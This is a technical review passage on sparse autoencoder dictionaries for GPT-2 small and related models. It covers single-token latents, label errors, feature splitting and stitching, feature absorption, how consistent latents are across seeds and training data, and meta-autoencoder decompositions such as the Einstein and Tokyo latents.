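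Most latents have no agreed correct description to check them against. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore studied the simplest kind, latents that respond to one word and its variants. They examined 3.9 million latents in six models, including all 294,912 in res-jb.

Their detection rule uses the 20 tokens that activate a latent most and has three conditions. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations, then

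$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

must be at least 0.3. Variants of a single word must fill at least 60% of the 20 places. The token must also begin with a space, which excludes fragments of words. If the highest activation is 10, for example, the second can be at most 7, and 12 of the 20 places must go to the same word. One latent that qualifies has a gap of 0.40, and all its top tokens are forms of "follow".

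GPT-2 small has 364 such latents, or 0.12% of the latents in all 12 dictionaries. Cho and colleagues give 1.48% because they divide by the size of one dictionary. Layer 0 has 331 of the 364 (91%), layer 1 has 17, and the other ten layers have 16 between them. The total depends heavily on the rule, falling to 148 with stricter thresholds and rising to 4,227 if word fragments are included.

The concentration in layer 0 is less surprising given that the layer-0 dictionary takes only embeddings as input. *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* (2024) found that about 50 of its latents respond to position, while almost all the others respond only to the token. Cho and colleagues add that few of these latents single out one whole word. The words they single out tend to be moderately common, with 66.5% ranking between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, compared with 26.7% for the other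 latents.

Between layers 0 and 1 the dictionaries change abruptly. Cho and colleagues took the 50 main directions of variation among each dictionary's decoder directions and measured the angles $\theta_i$ between the two resulting subspaces:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \cos\theta_i.$$

The alignment between subspaces, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, is 0.26 between layers 0 and 1, 0.95 between layers 1 and 2, and above 0.9 on average after that. The score of 0.26 is close to chance. For two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the squared cosines average 50/768, or 0.065, so the expected score is at most about 0.26. Individual latents show a similar pattern. At layer 0, 86.8% of them have no counterpart at layer 1 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, while only 16.0% of those at layer 1 lack one at layer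 2.

The first layer does not erase what the embeddings contain, however. Balcells and colleagues found pairs of latents across the same gap whose activations correlate at 0.97 to 0.99, including the first step of the "panic" chain. The first layer most likely writes the token's identity again in new directions. Its output is also much larger than the embedding. In Bloom's table, the latents' activations on a token add up to 4.58 on average at layer 0 and 41.04 at layer 1, so the original embedding is a small part of what the second dictionary reconstructs.

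### What ablating single-token latents shows

Cho and colleagues then subtracted single-token latents from the residual stream and measured the logit of each latent's word. They chose the latents for this test by how closely the decoder direction matches a token's embedding. In GPT-2 small, they tested 220 latents at one layer. The words' logits fell significantly more than when random latents with similar activations were ablated. After the subtraction, the word's rank at that layer stayed within twice its original value for only 26.8% of the latents.

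This drop in the logit is weaker evidence of a function than it seems. The latent is active when the model reads the word, but the test measures the logit for producing the same word next. Since GPT-2 small embeds and scores tokens with the same matrix, subtracting a direction close to a word's embedding lowers that word's logit almost automatically. Cho and colleagues checked for this effect in two larger models, though not in GPT-2 small, by ablating other latents whose directions were as close to the word's embedding as they could find. Ablating single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more in eight of nine tests, but at layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B the comparison latents still lowered it by 1.32 on average, against 1.91 for the single-token ones.

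In the larger models, ablation had a significant effect at 178 of the 208 layers tested, counting each set of autoencoders separately. The results depended on which set of autoencoders was used. On Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant at 9 of 26 layers with Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders and at 18 of 25 with a community set that uses BatchTopK, a variant of TopK. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating a latent for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered the word's logit by 0.38 in one set and by 2.72 in the other.

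By contrast, in a third family, LlamaScope, the word kept roughly its original rank after 96% to 98% of ablations. But Cho and colleagues tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, so the difference could come from the models. The comparisons within Gemma are better evidence, and they suggest that an ablation result for a res-jb latent may not hold for the matching latent in OpenAI's TopK dictionaries, even though both sets of dictionaries were trained on GPT-2 small.

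### How dashboards and labels go wrong

When Bloom released res-jb, he warned that the texts that activate a latent most can be very misleading. Lists of the tokens a latent promotes can also mislead. The full distribution for latent 89 at layer 8 shows that it promotes words in capitals generally, but its dashboard suggests that it promotes tokens made of a space and two capital letters.

Dashboards are also limited by the texts they sample. One layer-0 latent looks like a detector for arrows such as "->", but *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* found that it also activates on "leep" late in a long text. The dashboards cannot show this because their prompts stop at 128 tokens and never reach the later positions, whose embeddings were missing from res-jb's training data.

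Automatic labels add errors of their own. Neuronpedia shows two labels for latent 6,412 at layer 0, one about positions or statements being taken and the other about positive actions or outcomes. Another layer-0 latent has the labels "phrases related to strategic positioning or planning" and, from a newer model, "instances of the word 'positioning' and its variations". The first label can't be right, because a layer-0 latent is computed from one token at a time and can't detect a phrase. Sometimes the labels agree, as they do for a layer-2 latent for logos, but two language models given the same examples can make the same mistake.

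Balcells and colleagues caught several labelling errors by looking for neighbouring latents with nearly identical activations but different labels. GPT-3.5 had described one latent as "words related to padding or cushioning", but it responds to the words "pad" and "pads". Another was labelled as a geographical location but responds to the letters "ria". Even among the single-token latents that Cho and colleagues found, only 64% have a label that contains the word.

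*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well such descriptions work. One language model described latents from GPT-2 autoencoders, and another used the descriptions to tell texts that activate a latent from texts that don't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 100 random latents, the scores were between 0.71 and 0.76. For the 100 latents whose ablation damaged the model most, they ranged from 0.47 to 0.73, so the descriptions were sometimes no better than chance. *FADE* (2025) found a similar problem in Gemma-2, where many of Neuronpedia's labels for latents were inaccurate.

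A label can also correctly describe the text that activates a latent but miss how the latent affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a latent that is active on text about business and competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". They amplified latents while a model wrote text, then asked a language model to use only the label to pick the resulting texts out of three sets. For residual-stream latents in Gemma-2, labels based on activating texts led to the right choice 49.2% of the time and labels based on the logit lens 56.5%, compared with 33% for guessing. They report similar trends for 2,880 latents from OpenAI's GPT-2 small dictionaries.

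### Correlation and cause between layers

Better labels would still not show whether a latent affects the model's output. The "cryptographic keys" latent was active on a whole group of failed prompts, but ablating it did not fix them. Similarly, almost identical activations do not show that a latent in one layer drives a latent in another, because both may respond to the same word by separate routes.

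Balcells and colleagues tested this on a sample of pairs by setting the earlier latent to zero and measuring the change in the later one. They added the reconstruction error back in, so that flaws in the dictionary would not affect the result. The average effect was larger for pairs with a higher correlation, but the relationship was weak. Some pairs with no effect may still be linked, because a second latent at the earlier layer can affect the later one in the same way when the first is missing.

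Comparing decoder directions cannot replace such tests. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small. They looked for cases where a latent in the residual stream and one in the next MLP layer's output together predict a third latent after that layer, then ablated the MLP latent. In 88.0% of the 38,125 cases where the ablation had a strong effect, neither of the first two latents had a decoder cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the third. If GPT-2 small behaves similarly, many of the layer-0 latents without a geometric match at layer 1 could still affect latents there.

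## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes and training runs

Researchers compare dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small that differ in only one respect, such as the number of latents, the random seed or the training text. They do this to separate the effects of training the dictionaries from what the model represents.

### Eight dictionaries for one layer

As dictionaries get larger, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones. Anthropic researchers described this feature splitting in 2023. One of their dictionaries had a latent for base64 text, which encodes binary data as ordinary characters, and a larger dictionary had three in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Larger dictionaries can also cover things that smaller ones miss. A later Anthropic study found latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller dictionary did not represent.

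Bloom's feature-splitting release can be used to study this in GPT-2 small. It has eight dictionaries for layer 8, which double in size from 768 latents, the same as the number of dimensions in the residual stream, to 98,304. Leask and colleagues, who used them for the main study of dictionary size, report that all eight had the same training text, learning rate and sparsity penalty. The table shows six of them. Loss recovered is measured against removing the activation (zero) or replacing it with its average (mean).

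| Latents | L0 | Mean squared error | Loss recovered (zero) | Loss recovered (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The first doubling of dictionary size cuts the error by 18% and the last by only 6%. From 3,072 latents upwards, larger dictionaries have lower error with about the same number of active latents (L0). The two smallest dictionaries use fewer active latents, which probably explains some of their extra error.

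On the release page, *Feature Splitting SAEs*, Bloom says he used the same method as for his earlier dictionaries. But the new dictionary with 24,576 latents has an L0 of 42.9, while he reported 65.47 for the res-jb dictionary of the same size at layer 8, so either the training or the measurement must have differed. It is safest to treat them as two dictionaries whose latent indices don't correspond. Neuronpedia also lists the new set separately, as *Feature Splitting for GPT2-Small*, with identifiers such as 8-res_fs12288-jb.

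### How stitching works

To find out what a larger dictionary adds, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one dictionary into another and measured the reconstruction error, a method they call SAE stitching. Let $A$ be the latents kept from the smaller dictionary and $B$ those taken from the larger one. The stitched reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \alpha\, b_0 + (1-\alpha)\, b_1 + \sum_{i \in A} f_{0,i}(x)\, d_{0,i} + \sum_{j \in B} f_{1,j}(x)\, d_{1,j}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|A|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

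The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the smaller and larger dictionaries, $f$ is a latent's activation, $d$ is its decoder direction, and $b$ is a dictionary's decoder bias. Each latent keeps its own encoder, so its activation does not depend on which other latents are present. How the biases are weighted makes little difference, because they are nearly identical in all eight dictionaries.

Suppose the residual stream contains a feature at strength 2. If the smaller dictionary misses it, adding a latent for it reduces the squared error from 4 to 0. If the smaller dictionary already reconstructs it, the same latent adds it a second time and raises the squared error from 0 to 4. The change in error shows whether a latent adds new information or repeats what the smaller dictionary already captures.

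Trying every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues used a shortcut. They call a latent $j$ in the larger dictionary novel if

$$\max_i \cos(d_{1,j},\, d_{0,i}) < 0.7,$$

and a reconstruction latent otherwise. They chose 0.7 after adding the latents of the 1,536 dictionary to the 768 one, each on its own. Latents below that similarity tended to lower the error, and those above it tended to raise it. The threshold is specific to these dictionaries. In two dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding value was 0.4.

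To determine which latents a reconstruction latent should replace, Leask and colleagues drew a bipartite graph linking each latent in the smaller dictionary to any latent in the larger one whose cosine similarity to it is above the threshold. They then swapped each connected group as a whole. A group with one latent from the smaller dictionary and two from the larger is a case of feature splitting. In other groups, several latents from the smaller dictionary are linked to the same latent in the larger one, which splitting does not explain.

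They used these two operations to move from 768 latents to 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and finally 12,288. At each stage they first added the novel latents one by one, which raised L0 and lowered the error. Then they swapped the connected groups, which lowered L0 because the larger dictionary represents the same content with fewer active latents. The swaps also improved reconstruction on average, although most individual swaps made it slightly worse.

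### What the larger dictionary adds

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 are novel compared with the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary cuts its error by almost 10%, roughly half the improvement from doubling its size.

One of the 657 is active on the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the 768 dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Leask and colleagues compared the reconstruction error of both dictionaries on tokens where this latent is active and on tokens where it is not:

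| Dictionary | Latent inactive | Latent active | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |

Both dictionaries do worse on "make sure" than on other tokens, so the phrase is harder than average to reconstruct. But the smaller dictionary's disadvantage also grows by 0.296, from 0.478 on other tokens to 0.774 on this phrase, as one would expect if it lacked something specific to the phrase. The averages over all 657 latents show a similar pattern.

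Chance differences between training runs cannot explain most of the 657 unmatched latents. When Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of the same size, only 6% of latents lacked a match, compared with 43% here.

However, the cosine rule can misclassify latents. If a latent's direction is the sum of two perpendicular directions of equal length, its cosine similarity with each is 0.71, just enough for a match. With three such directions, the similarity is 0.58, so a latent that only combines three existing ones would count as novel. Such cases are probably a minority, because adding one of these latents should raise the error, and most latents below the threshold lower it.

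Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete dictionary of indivisible features. The stitching results show directly that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. The largest has no bigger one to compare it with, but the error was still falling at 98,304 latents, and the two Gemma dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, showed the same pattern. A much larger dictionary could still turn out to be complete, but its latents might not be the features researchers were looking for.

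### Why sparsity favours merged latents

Leask and colleagues use a simple example to show how a larger dictionary can end up with latents that are compounds of simpler features. In their example, a model represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for every combination, so that a blue square activates only one.

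Merging two features into one latent lowers the L1 penalty. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and both features have strength 1, the activations of two separate latents add up to 2. A merged latent with a direction of length 1 gives the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, so the penalty is 29% lower. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents but 100 merged ones, so merging should be more common in large dictionaries.

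Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more general result. Suppose a dictionary has two perpendicular unit directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the loss is half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. The best activations are each smaller by $\lambda$ than perfect reconstruction requires, which leaves an error of $\lambda(v_1 + v_2)$. A new latent with direction $(v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$ has a dot product of $1.41\lambda$ with this error, so giving it a small activation $\varepsilon$ lowers the reconstruction term by about $1.41\lambda\varepsilon$ and raises the penalty by only $\lambda\varepsilon$. The extra latent therefore lowers the total loss, even though $v_1$ and $v_2$ could already reconstruct the input perfectly. The proof covers features that vary in several dimensions and assumes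 the best possible activations for every input. It does not apply to TopK, which has no penalty on the sum of the activations.

In GPT-2 small, some connected groups join several small-dictionary latents to one large-dictionary latent, which is the pattern that merging would produce. Leask and colleagues followed up on these groups with a meta-autoencoder, which breaks a dictionary's decoder directions into simpler parts.

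### Feature absorption

A related problem arises when one feature always comes with another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary could activate two latents on it, one for the word and one for the initial letter. Training favors fewer active latents, so the dictionary may instead build the S direction into the "short" latent and leave the "starts with S" latent off. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. It leaves a latent that looks like a detector for initial S but misses some words for no obvious reason. Dashboards are unlikely to reveal the gap because they show where a latent is active.

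Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four perpendicular features and a dictionary of four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one feature occurred only alongside a more common one. The common feature's latent now switched off whenever the rarer feature was present, and the decoder direction of the rarer feature's latent combined both features. Because the data were simple and the dictionary had one latent for each feature, neither a shortage of latents nor complicated features can be the cause.

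The "short" example comes from a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. One latent detects initial S fairly well but doesn't activate on "short", where a latent for that word activates instead. Ablating the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the S component from the latent's direction. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, but those dictionaries were for Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, not GPT-2 small.

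Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption in dictionaries they trained on GPT-2 small's residual stream before layer 7. They identified the main latents for each initial letter and estimated how much of the letter's signal other latents carried in their place. With TopK and an L0 of 60, the average was 11% to 12% whether the dictionary had 12,288, 24,576 or 49,152 latents. With an L0 of 240, it was 15.4%, 23.1% and 19.3% for the same three sizes. Making the dictionary larger therefore neither eliminated absorption nor consistently increased it.

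The increase with L0 is surprising if pressure for sparsity causes absorption, although allowing more active latents also means that more of them can carry part of the signal. Dalili and Mahdavi also tested ten families of words, such as weekdays, countries and colours. For the TopK dictionary with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, average absorption was 52.7%, but the standard deviation across three seeds was 18 points. Their design, which replaces single directions with groups of six, lowered average absorption to 23.9% but reconstructed the activations slightly less well.

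These figures do not give an absorption rate for res-jb, which uses an L1 penalty. The small dictionary in which Chanin and colleagues produced absorption also used an L1 penalty, so there is no reason to think res-jb is immune. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of the measure that also detects partial absorption.

### What changes with the random seed

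Paulo and Belrose's two often-quoted figures for matched latents, 30% on Llama 3 8B and 42% for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, come from models other than GPT-2 small. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairs that maximized total cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

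Leask and colleagues' figure of 94% does concern GPT-2 small. Their matching method, which compared only decoder directions and let several latents share a match, probably doesn't explain the gap, since Paulo and Belrose got almost the same result when they took each latent's nearest neighbour. The type of autoencoder matters more. Leask and colleagues used a ReLU with an L1 penalty, while the 42% and 30% are for TopK. When Paulo and Belrose trained several types on GPT-2, those with an L1 penalty also agreed more across seeds.

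Gerasimov and colleagues provide the most detailed figures for GPT-2 small. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the residual stream after layer 7, the same point used for the feature-splitting dictionaries. The runs differed only in their initial weights. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents had matches in either nearly all of them or almost none. The table compares several types of autoencoder, including JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which its activation is zero.

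| Type | L0 | Variance explained | Latents recurring in at least 95% of runs | Latents recurring in at most 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Res-jb belongs to the most reproducible type of dictionary, so its latents are less likely to be peculiar to one training run than those from OpenAI's TopK dictionaries. However, that type also reconstructs the activations worst. Agreement between runs also does not show that a latent matches a feature of the model, because if the L1 penalty favours a merged "blue square" latent, it does so in every run.

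In a further set of TopK dictionaries, the share of latents that almost never recurred fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. At layer 7, the share fell as training increased from 10 million tokens towards 10 billion, then levelled off at about 8%.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much unstable latents, those that fail to recur, matter by removing random sets of latents from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents are active less often, yet removing the stable ones still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the automatic labels for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable latents, whose labels more often describe phrases and constructions.

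A good label does not guarantee that a latent is stable, however. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents recurred from run to run, yet their automatic labels could still score highly. Good reconstruction does not guarantee stability either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B. Training on 5 million tokens gave a reconstruction close to that of a dictionary trained on 500 million, but only 2% of the latents matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

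A few latents recur across dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small, even when both the size and the training method change. Gao and colleagues examined the most frequently active latents in a range of their layer-8 dictionaries. The top two were always the same: one becomes more active as a text goes on, and the other is active mostly near the beginning. The third always responds strongly to the first token, and another recurring latent responds to repetition. None of them seems to represent a word or a topic, and many of their weaker activations have no clear interpretation.

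### What changes with the training text

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025), a blog post, compares the effects of the seed and the training text. The figures below are for TopK dictionaries at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. A latent counts as matched if its decoder direction is similar enough to one in the other dictionary. The dictionaries trained on different texts each have 12,288 latents.

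| What differs | Latents with a match |
| --- | --- |
| Seed, 3,072 latents | 83% |
| Seed, 6,144 latents | 66% |
| Seed, 12,288 latents | 55% |
| Text: the Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| Text: OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| Text: OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |

Switching between OpenWebText and RedPajama altered the dictionary far more than changing the seed did, even though both datasets consist largely of ordinary web text. TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, unsurprisingly leads to different latents too. The model was the same throughout, so which latents appear must depend partly on what is common in the dictionary's training text, not only on what GPT-2 small represents.

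Dictionaries trained on different web texts reconstructed each other's texts reasonably well, although the errors were two to three times as large as on their own texts. They seem to cover much of the same activation space but divide it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar for dictionaries trained with different random seeds, where the subspaces recur even though the individual latents don't. OpenWebText is probably a good choice for GPT-2 small because it imitates the model's training data, but Bloom's decision to use it still affects which latents res-jb contains.

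The same post supports the stitching results with a different type of autoencoder. About 89% of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072 had a match in a dictionary of 12,288, but only 26% of the larger dictionary's latents had a match in the smaller one. A larger dictionary learns most of what a smaller one does, along with much that the smaller one doesn't.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a practical way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses. Leask and colleagues likewise advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. When they tried to predict properties such as the sentiment of a review from a single latent, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy depended on the dataset. In another test, they ablated the latents for one category and checked whether classifiers for the other categories still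 worked. Larger dictionaries generally did worse on this test, even though they had lower reconstruction error.

*Position* (2025), an opinion paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, argues that the field should instead prioritize consistency between training runs, because research built on latents that change from run to run is less reliable and wastes effort.

Which side is right depends on the claim. If ablating a latent changes GPT-2 small's output in a useful way, that result holds whether or not another training run would have found the latent. Claims about what the model contains need more evidence. Searching the 768-latent dictionary for "make sure" would find nothing, but this would not show that GPT-2 small fails to represent the phrase. Nor does the number of latents about a topic show how many features the model has for it, since that number changes with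 dictionary size. Such claims are easy to check at layer 8, where eight sizes are available, but res-jb has only one size for most other layers.

Dictionaries can be made more consistent across training runs with little loss in reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several TopK runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK dictionary. A modest number of runs provided enough stable latents to fill most of it.

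## Decomposing a dictionary with a meta-autoencoder

If a latent in a large dictionary is a compound, such as a "blue square" latent, its decoder direction should split into simpler directions. Leask and colleagues, who give this example, trained a meta-autoencoder to test this.

### How the meta-autoencoder works

A decoder direction is a vector of 768 numbers, just like the activation vectors that an ordinary autoencoder takes as input. Leask and colleagues therefore used the 49,152 decoder directions of one layer-8 dictionary for GPT-2 small as training data. The meta-autoencoder rebuilds each direction $d_i$ as

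$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j a_{ij}\, m_j,$$

where $m_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, $a_{ij}$ is its activation on latent $i$, and $b$ is a bias. There are 2,304 meta-latents, and on average four are active per direction. The number varies because BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch instead of a fixed number for each input.

The method only works if there are far fewer meta-latents than latents, because a meta-autoencoder with 49,152 meta-latents, one per latent, could copy every direction. With 2,304, each meta-latent is active on an average of about 85 latents, so it has to capture something they share.

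### Einstein, rugby and Android

The best-known example is latent 11,329, which is active on references to Einstein. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, the blog post that introduced the method, list its six parts. They also list the latents closest to it in a dictionary of 3,072:

| Meta-latent | Activation | Closest latents among the 3,072 | Cosine similarity |
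| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| science and scientists | 0.31 | economics, maths or physics | 0.39 |
| prominent figures | 0.30 | science and scientists | 0.39 |
| cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | prominent figures | 0.37 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany or Germans | 0.31 |
| electricity and energy | 0.20 | the Moon, asteroids and spacecraft | 0.30 |
| words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organizations | 0.29 |

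The first four parts fit Einstein well. Electricity fits less well, since he is known for relativity and quantum theory, and the last part concerns only the spelling. The squared activations add up to about 0.37, so if the six directions are perpendicular and all the vectors have length 1, the parts account for roughly 37% of the Einstein direction.

Other decompositions are less tidy. The latent for the Android operating system splits into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The last part may come from Android's association with Silicon Valley, but it doesn't describe Android itself. The rugby latent has parts for sports activities, sports leagues, actions, words starting with R, and Ireland, though many other countries also play rugby. A latent for "parted", as in "parted ways", combines endings, the word "part", phrases like "square off", collaborations, and crossings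 or boundaries. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues suggest that the part for crossings may help predict words like "way". The parts of a latent can therefore reflect meaning, spelling, grammar or likely next words.

Some meta-latents have no clear interpretation. The most common one is active on 2% of the latents, and Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues think it may be an average direction for whatever the other meta-latents explain poorly.

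### How good the decompositions are

The meta-autoencoder explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. If the directions were random, the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would explain only about 5% of the variance of each one. Training would raise that figure somewhat, but not close to 55%, so the latents share a lot of structure.

To test whether the parts make sense, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each latent from texts that activate it and each meta-latent from the latents it is active on. For each of 1,000 random latents, they then gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of that latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

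This test was fairly easy. The four wrong options were random latents, so knowing that a latent relates to Germany and science would usually be enough to pick out Einstein. Distinguishing him from Edison, who has his own latent in the same dictionary, would be harder. The descriptions of the parts were also based partly on the latent that GPT-4o-mini had to identify, because those parts are active on it. Leask and colleagues did not report a baseline score for parts chosen in some other way, which matters because automated tests can be lenient. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that ordinary autoencoders with some weights frozen at random values had interpretability scores comparable to those of fully trained ones.

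Better evidence comes from the smaller dictionaries. Many meta-latents closely match a latent in the 3,072-latent dictionary, even when they have no close match in the 49,152-latent dictionary they came from. When Leask and colleagues replaced every meta-latent's direction with that of the most similar latent from a smaller dictionary and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. The smaller dictionaries learned from GPT-2 small's activations rather than from decoder directions, so the meta-latents are not just a by-product of training the meta-autoencoder.

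The two methods find similar parts, but which latents share them depends considerably on the method. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues first linked every pair of latents that share a meta-latent. They then linked every pair that resembles the same latent in the 3,072-latent dictionary, choosing a similarity threshold that gave the same number of links. Only 28.92% of the links coincided.

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues also trained one meta-autoencoder on all eight layer-8 dictionaries to see what happens when a latent splits. In the dictionary with 24,576 latents, a latent for "talk" has a single part, for talking. It splits into seven latents in the next larger dictionary, most of which add other parts to that one. The latent for "let's talk about" adds a part for "let's" and another for the topic of a conversation. The latent for "talking point" and "talking head" adds a part for verbs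 used as adjectives and, strangely, one for profanity. Simple latents seem to turn into compounds as the dictionary grows, but the training data may exaggerate this. Broad latents recur in several of the eight dictionaries, which makes the meta-autoencoder more likely to give each of them its own meta-latent.

### Does a decomposable direction make a compound latent?

Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large dictionaries often consist of simpler units. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues give a reason to expect this. When a model reads "Einstein", it probably also represents that he was German and a scientist. Since these facts always accompany the name, the sparsest dictionary has one Einstein latent that writes all of them. This is the same mechanism as feature absorption.

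But directions can also have interpretable parts just because words occur in similar contexts. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) applied the same kind of sparse decomposition to word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. It used about 2,000 directions and at most five per word, which is close to the meta-autoencoder's numbers. Most of the parts were interpretable, and they usually corresponded to different senses of a word, such as those of "spring". A single use of "spring" normally has only one of these senses, so decomposing a direction into interpretable parts doesn't show that all the parts are present at once.

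A commenter on the 2024 post raised a related objection, that one could probably train a somewhat lossy meta-autoencoder even on an ideal dictionary. A co-author replied that the latents of an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating them, so there would be nothing to find. That reply seems too strong, because GPT-2 small could have an indivisible feature for Einstein whose direction lies close to the one for German, since both make similar next words likely. German would still appear as a part of Einstein in the meta-autoencoder's decomposition.

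The unexplained 45% of the variance might contain further shared parts that four meta-latents per direction cannot capture, or something unique to each latent. The second is quite plausible for the Einstein latent, because the six listed parts would also suit other German scientists whose names start with E. In that case, the latent would still be a compound, but the list would be missing its most distinctive part.

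The size of a part also doesn't show how much it matters to the model. Chanin and colleagues removed a small S component from the "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B. The latent's cosine similarity with the direction for initial S was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main "starts with S" latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Leask and colleagues did not run a comparable test of whether later layers use the German part of the Einstein latent. Even if they do, the combined effect of several parts may not equal the sum of their separate effects. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that a linear decoder doesn't show whether it will, because later computation can make features reinforce or suppress each other.

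### Moving Tokyo to France

The 2024 post includes an informal test on GPT-2 small's output, which the 2025 paper leaves out. The dictionary's Tokyo latent has four meta-latents and its Paris latent has five, and both include the same meta-latent for cities. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues first replaced the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris latent while the model processed sentences about Tokyo. They then rebuilt the Tokyo latent without its meta-latents for cities, Japan and names starting with T, and added the Paris meta-latent for features of Romance languages.

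The table shows the log probability of the answer for Tokyo minus that of the answer for Paris. A positive number means the model still assigns a higher probability to the answer for Tokyo.

| Attribute | Unmodified | Whole latent replaced | Selected parts replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country (Japan or France) | 5.8 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| Language (Japanese or French) | 6.8 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| Continent (Asia or Europe) | 2.4 | −1.3 | 1.2 |
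| Currency (yen or euro) | 3.8 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

Replacing the whole latent changes all four answers. Replacing selected parts changes Tokyo's language to French and its currency to the euro but leaves its country as Japan. This is some evidence that the model can use the parts separately, which comparing directions cannot show.

This is weak evidence, though, because Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues found the edit by trying every combination of parts. If they could remove any of Tokyo's four parts and add any of the four that only Paris has, there were 256 combinations but only 16 possible patterns of answers, so some of them would probably produce an interesting pattern by chance. They used only a few cities and didn't check what else the edits changed. The model also rarely gives these answers. Even without an edit, "Japan" had a probability of only about 1 in 69,000.

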